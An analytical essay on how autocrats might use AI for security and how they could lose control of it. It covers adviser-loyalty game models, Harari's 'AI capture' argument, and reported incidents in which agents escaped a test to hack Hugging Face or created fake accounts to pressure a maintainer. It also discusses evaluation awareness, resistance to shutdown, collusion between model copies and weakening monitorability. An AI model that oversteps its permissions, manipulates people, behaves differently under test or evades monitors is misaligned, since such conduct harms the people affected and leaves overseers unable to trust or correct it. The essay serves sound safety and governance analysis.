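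The state would have to worry about someone stealing the model. Even a large model can fit on a few portable drives, and a thief could query it for years, whereas a stolen bulletin reveals only one day's news. The theft would do limited damage if the model contained only information already available from foreign models, such as what happened in 1989, but far more if the agency had trained it on secret estimates of public opinion. The agency could keep those estimates in a separate database and let the model retrieve only what each official was cleared to see, but then an official in one province might not learn that the same protest was starting in the next.

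Officials might also become less loyal once they read the estimates. A governor who learns that 60 per cent of the country opposes the ruler has reason to seek allies in the opposition.

### Loyalty or competence

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) put this fear into a mathematical model of what they call a degenerate autocracy. When a rival challenges the ruler, the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q* but can't tell whether he is. He hires an adviser whose competence, *θ*, is the probability that the adviser reads the situation correctly. If the adviser warns him, the ruler adopts a costly but safe policy and survives.

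An adviser who sees danger can instead say that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler chooses a risky policy and falls, and the opposition gives the adviser a reward *R*. If the adviser has misread the situation, the ruler survives and inflicts a punishment *π*. Honesty earns a wage *w*. An adviser who sees danger therefore lies if

*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*)(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

Let *q* be 25 per cent, the wage 1 and the punishment 9. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time will lie only for a reward above about 13.9, while one who is right 95 per cent of the time will lie for anything above 2.6. The better adviser is surer that the ruler will fall, so he fears punishment less.

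Repression makes this worse. A ruler who has executed his rivals can expect the same treatment if he loses power, so he cares more about loyalty and chooses less able advisers, whose bad advice leads to disastrous decisions. Egorov and Sonin point out that Putin has promoted as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high office. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov describes Putin's early economic policies as relatively sound and says he came to care more and more about keeping power. This history fits the model but doesn't prove that Putin made those appointments because he feared betrayal.

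If the opposition had nothing to offer an AI adviser, *R* would be zero and the AI would never gain by lying, however competent it was. The ruler could then choose the most capable system available. An honest AI that was right 95 per cent of the time would miss the danger in 1.25 per cent of challenges, compared with 7.5 per cent for an honest adviser who was right 70 per cent of the time.

But the opposition could still bribe the engineer who maintains the AI or the minister who reads its briefings. In the model's terms, a frank AI makes these people more competent, because they learn when the ruler is really in danger, and so they will betray him for a smaller bribe. The ruler could keep the briefings to himself, but his officials would then have worse information, and nobody else could spot the AI's mistakes.

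The ruler would also need to be confident that the AI had no reason of its own to betray him. If he doubted this, he might prefer a weaker system that technicians he trusted could understand, much as he now prefers a bodyguard to an expert. He could test a stronger system's loyalty with thousands of fake offers from plotters, but it might pass every time only because it recognised the tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 sided with users over the grader because it took the conflict between them to be a test.

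Repressive rulers would therefore probably choose AI partly for loyalty, though perhaps less so than when they choose people. A police chief who is too able can become a rival for power. A ruler who believed that his AI couldn't become a rival would have less reason to settle for a mediocre one, especially if foreign enemies were using the best.

### Orders that people refuse

Police and soldiers sometimes refuse to use force against a crowd. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fled in December 1989 as the army was changing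 sides.

A ruler has to allow for refusals before he gives an order. If an operation depends on ten commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only 35 per cent. He can also learn from refusals. Xu went to prison for his, and a general who accepts that risk gives stronger evidence of his opinion than any survey could. Conscripts may come from the same towns as the protesters, so their reluctance can also reveal how the public feels.

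Obedient armed machines would remove the limit. In the game by Gehlbach and his co-authors, a moderately repressive ruler gambles that a cheering crowd is sincere, because deploying troops would mean a loss equal to 60 per cent of what power is worth. If machines cut that loss to 20 per cent, he would deploy force every time and survive, although nearly half of the deployments would be needless.

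In the game, the ruler loses little when he stops hearing refusals, because he survives whether or not people support him. A real ruler also needs taxes, workers and soldiers for foreign wars, and a hated policy can deprive him of all of these without causing a revolt. He could ask his AI how many soldiers would have refused an order, but the answer would be another estimate of hidden opinion that nobody could check. He could ignore that estimate more easily than he could ignore a general who refused to leave his barracks.

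AI could refuse too, since developers train many commercial models to turn down harmful requests. But an agency that controls its own model can train it to obey, and would have strong reason to do so before giving the model weapons.

Some people could still refuse orders, including the technicians who maintain the machines and the programmers who decide when the machines may fire. A ruler could pay a few hundred specialists well and watch them closely, which he can't do with 100,000 conscripts. The specialists would probably refuse less often than conscripts, but a single programmer who refused might be able to disable the whole force.

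## Could the ruler lose control of an autonomous security system?

A ruler can watch, pay or arrest the specialists who maintain his security system. But he could lose control of it even if they all stayed loyal, because the AI might act against his intentions in ways nobody could correct or stop.

Studies of cameras and censorship filters provide almost no evidence about how likely a ruler is to lose control of an autonomous security system. Face-matching software receives an image and returns a score. It has no goal, so it has no reason to get around obstacles, and it can't send messages or give orders. However long researchers studied it, they would learn only how often it was wrong. Such software has never deceived the police, but only because it can do so little, so its record would not carry over to an AI that ran the security ministry.

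The evidence has to come from AI agents, models that receive a goal and some tools and choose their own steps. Most of it comes from American and British tests of programming and hacking, and none of it concerns an agent running a security agency.

### How an AI could capture a dictator

In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its masters, but by the time he wrote *Nexus* (2024), he thought dictators might be the people most likely to lose control of it.

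Harari starts his argument, in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, with how dictators fall. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Modern dictators have also fallen mostly to insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. Coups have become rarer since the Cold War, but a dictator still has good reason to fear his colleagues.

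Harari argues that when one person holds all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". His example in *Nexus* is the emperor Tiberius, who moved to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to decide what news reached him. Tiberius still gave the orders, but he based them on what Sejanus let him know.

An AI that reads every file and writes the morning briefing would control what the ruler learns, as Sejanus did for the emperor Tiberius. Harari imagines such an AI calling a dictator at four in the morning to report that the defence minister will kill him within hours, and asking for permission to strike first. The dictator has no time to check, and the minister would deny it whether or not he was guilty. A dictator who always trusts such warnings lets the AI decide which ministers survive, but one who ignores them may be killed by a real plotter.

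In the Wired essay "Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms", Harari adds that dictatorships rule by terror, which doesn't work on algorithms. He also argues that an AI that had learned to manipulate the US president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, while in a dictatorship it might need to manipulate only one suspicious ruler.

The history in this argument is sound, but it explains only why a chief adviser has so much power. Sejanus was ambitious before he got the job, whereas Harari still has to show that an AI would want to use its position against the ruler, or would do so while pursuing another goal.

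He also makes manipulation sound easier than it often was. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia got a letter to him on Capri accusing Sejanus of plotting, and Tiberius had Sejanus executed. Other people also matter in a dictatorship, since an order to arrest the defence minister has little effect if the army refuses to carry it out. That protection would shrink if the ruler had already replaced the people who might refuse.

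### A fault, a stolen password and a badly chosen goal

People use "loss of control" for several failures with different causes. One is a fault that spreads before anyone can stop it, which can happen even in software that has no goals. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after it installed new software incorrectly and old code began sending orders to the stock market.

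In a security agency, one program may mistake another's response for an emergency. Suppose a program wrongly detects a mutiny and moves troops to stop it, and a second program classifies the troop movements as another mutiny. If each false alarm causes 1.5 new ones on average and each round takes a minute, a single mistake produces about 58 new alarms in the tenth minute and more than 3,300 in the twentieth. An officer who needs fifteen minutes to reach the minister will be too late to prevent an attack on a loyal barracks, which the state can't reverse as it could a mistaken fine. Better AI should make fewer of these mistakes and might recognise the feedback loop, but it would also act faster. Requiring a person to approve every troop movement would break the loop, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed that made automation attractive.

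Alternatively, someone could seize the system by gaining administrator access. Plotters have usually needed many officers to join them or stand aside. If AI controls arrests, communications and armed machines, plotters may need only a password and an engineer who knows how to use it. The AI would then obey them instead of the ruler. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that developers could train a secret loyalty into a model long before anyone used it.

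AI researchers worry most about a system that pursues aims of its own, or pursues its assigned aim by means nobody allowed. This could happen even if the system doesn't seek power for its own sake. Suppose a ministry tells an AI to keep protests below ten a month, and the ruler then considers releasing some political prisoners. The AI predicts that this would lead to 15 protests. It should tell him and leave the decision to him. But if it pursues only the target, it might hide the arguments for release or look for incriminating information about the minister who proposed it. It would also have a reason to stop the ruler from changing the target or switching the system off, since either would prevent it from keeping protests below ten.

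### What agents have done without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and the test measured how well they could exploit security flaws. Researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits but given them no direct internet access. The agents found a flaw that let them out, worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and broke into its servers to look for the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that they carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions" at high speed, and according to Tech Policy Press they went undetected for days.

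The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its usual safeguards were off, and it had real internet access, which was normal for the institute's hacking tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The attempt did no real harm.

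It is still the closest example here to Harari's scheming courtier, because the model tried to manipulate a person who stood between it and its goal. But its goal was to finish a test, and inventing supporters to persuade one programmer is far easier than manipulating a head of state for years.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the test in simulation to find out why this happened (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

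Using an AI in a security ministry could make this kind of mistake more likely. A cautious ruler would test his AI with invented plots, as he might test a bodyguard with fake bribes. After thousands of invented coups, the AI would have good reason to treat a real one as another test.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models at work. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, and nothing else as serious. All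 four occurred during hacking tests in which Claude had wrongly been told it had no internet access.

A ruler can't assume that the rate of four in 481 million records would hold for a security AI, because many of those records came from tasks in which the model had no internet access and little opportunity to do damage. A security AI would have access to phones, bank accounts and perhaps weapons every day. On the other hand, the known incidents come mostly from tests in which researchers asked models to hack and removed the models' usual safeguards.

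### Models that suspect a test

Tests may not reveal how a security AI would behave in use, because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one set of trials, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that such suspicions affected its choices, and found them in 43 per cent of the audit records it examined, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little idea of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse.

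Suppose an AI disobeys in one case in ten when it believes a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 trials, the testers will see it disobey about four times, or in 0.4 per cent of trials. If it suspects a test only half the time once deployed, it will disobey in 5 per cent of cases. The true gap could be much smaller, because a model may mention that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. A model could even disobey more often when it suspects a test, since Mythos 5 seems to have attacked people partly because it thought they were simulated.

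In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) think this is probably right, but mainly because the models aren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions.

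If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, then the present safety record is a poor guide to transformative AI.

### What Chinese officials say about it

The Chinese authorities now discuss loss of control openly. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

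According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But it is only one sentence in an essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and American export controls. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

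Other party writing shows the same mix of worry and enthusiasm. *Who Will Take the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary published on the journal's website after the Hugging Face incident, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that covers the earth in paperclips because making them is its only goal. Zhong Yan wants clear limits on what agents may decide and a record of what they do, but insists that refusing to develop or use AI is not the answer. He or she blames the incident partly on America's market-led approach. A later piece on Qiushi's website, *Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together* (2026), calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control at all times.

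Neither Zhong Yan nor the later piece discusses AI in China's own security agencies or specifies which humans should be in control. Because the party insists on leading everything, "human control" presumably means control by the party. The party therefore has both a selfish and a humanitarian reason to take loss of control seriously.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has given a lot of attention to what people might do with AI. In August 2025, for example, it warned that attackers could corrupt models by planting false text in their training data. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. If the security services think mainly about hostile people, they may suspect foreign interference when an AI agent misbehaves and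 miss a fault in their own training methods.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which standards officials released in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control as a principle. But the framework is nonbinding guidance, and China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so a ministry that builds a system for its own use would have to oversee the system's safety itself.

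### Would fear keep a ruler from delegating?

Autocrats have held back from automation before. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system to launch nuclear missiles if an American attack killed the country's leaders. As David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009), they built a version called Perimeter that left the final step to officers in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union wanted the protection of automatic retaliation but would not risk letting a machine start a nuclear war by mistake.

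China and the United States both seem wary of leaving military decisions to AI. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, the American treasury secretary announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in these decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

Keeping a human in charge of weapons would help against a fault that spreads too fast. It would help much less against capture, because in Harari's argument the AI misleads the human. The dictator who gets the call at four in the morning gives the order to kill his defence minister himself. To guard against this, he would have to limit which decisions rest on the AI's account of events, which is much harder than denying it control of weapons.

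A ruler might also delegate even if his fear is justified. Suppose he has a 6 per cent chance each year of losing power to his colleagues. An AI that watches them would cut this to 3 per cent, but add a 1 per cent chance that the AI itself brings him down. His total risk would fall to about 4 per cent a year, so his chance of lasting ten years would rise from 54 to 66 per cent. If the AI added 4 per cent instead of 1, he would be safer without it. But no ruler has ever lost power to an AI, so he has no record to help him judge which case he is in. He also has little reason to consider the harm to everyone else if the AI takes over.

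The ruler probably won't hand security over to AI in a single decision. One minister might let an AI summarise reports because his staff are overworked, and another might let it assign patrols. The officials who used to do this work then retire, and nobody trains replacements. Fear of the system is most useful to the ruler at the start, when he could still do without it, but that is also when he will have the least reason to fear it.

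A ruler could set up a strong independent body to check his AI, but Harari's *Nexus* points out that such a body could also limit him. An inspector who can overrule the AI's list of traitors might also overrule the ruler's list.

### If developers solve the problem

Alignment research may succeed in making future systems reliably do what the people in charge intend. Rulers could then rely on AI more safely than they have ever relied on people, and the strongest part of Harari's warning would no longer apply.

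This would leave the stolen password at least as dangerous as before. An AI with some ethical limits might refuse an order to arrest the entire cabinet, whoever gave it, but an AI trained to obey its administrator without question would carry out the arrests for anyone who could log in as the administrator. A ruler therefore has to choose between a system that might sometimes refuse his orders and one that will never refuse his successor's, even if that successor has just overthrown him.

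A method that works in principle could still fail in a security ministry if people there hide the system's failures. Anthropic's failures became public because the company and a government institute reported them and outsiders read the reports. An engineer in a security ministry who finds that the new system has misled the ruler would have to tell a superior who recommended it. Some officials will hide this, for the same reasons they hide strikes and epidemics. Better training methods might leave fewer failures to hide, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to hide them.

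### Democracies have agents too

The best-documented cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions all happened in democracies, where most of the leading AI companies are. Harari accepts that elected governments face the same danger as autocracies, but argues that power in a democracy is spread too widely for an AI to take it all by steering one person.

The response to the Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He said it was reckless of OpenAI not to take more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. According to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website, members of Congress proposed one law to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits. In an autocracy, no official could question the security ministry like this without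 the ruler's permission.

But the American checks were far from complete. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details. Experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. A company that runs the AI for an entire government could also become a single point of control, which democracies are supposed to lack.

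Harari's comparison of democracies and dictatorships is best understood as one of degree. A government's vulnerability depends on how many people an AI would have to mislead, and whether any of them have other sources of information. A democracy would lose some of its advantage if its ministers, judges and journalists all relied on the same assistant. A dictatorship run by a committee of rival factions might be harder for an AI to capture than one run by a single isolated ruler.

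### Rival agencies that run the same model

Dictators have long protected themselves from their security chiefs by dividing the work among rivals. Hafez al-Assad's Syria had four main intelligence agencies, which watched one another as well as the public. Each chief could gain the ruler's favour by exposing another, so a plotter had to deceive or recruit his rivals too. A ruler could do the same with AI by comparing daily briefings from three systems.

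Suppose three agencies each use a system that would mislead the ruler in one crisis out of 20. If the systems failed independently, all three would mislead him in one crisis out of 8,000. If they were copies of one model reading the same files, they would usually fail together, and the figure would be close to one in 20. If they were different models but four-fifths of each one's failures came from a weakness they all shared, it would still be about one in 25. When all three failed together, the ruler would take the agencies' agreement as confirmation.

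Human rivals are useful to a ruler because security chiefs who compete for budget have a reason to investigate each other. Copies of an AI model that has no career to advance would lack this motive, and the same lack of ambition was part of the case for expecting honest reports from it. If the copies share an unwanted aim, they might even help one another. Two plotting generals have to find out whether they can trust each other, and either may betray the plot first. Two copies could each predict what the other would do, so they might not need to exchange messages that the ruler could intercept.

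He could try to recreate the rivalry by using different models and rewarding each for catching the others' mistakes. Developers already do something similar, with one model reviewing another's actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties this kind of oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The AISI investigation found similar misbehaviour across providers, so buying from different companies also helps less than it might. A small autocracy may not have that option, because it buys its whole system from one foreign supplier. That supplier would also have some of the access a plotter needs.

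In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Greitens argues that rulers who fear coups split their security services into rival agencies, and that these agencies share information badly and use more violence because they can't identify the regime's real opponents. A ruler who used AI to combine the agencies would avoid that problem but lose much of his protection against a coup.

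The ruler would probably be safest keeping one agency that is staffed by people, has its own informants and relies as little as possible on the main AI's data. It would be slow, and its officers would still have reasons to flatter the ruler and conceal information. But if the AI accused the defence minister, the ruler could ask this agency to check the accusation.
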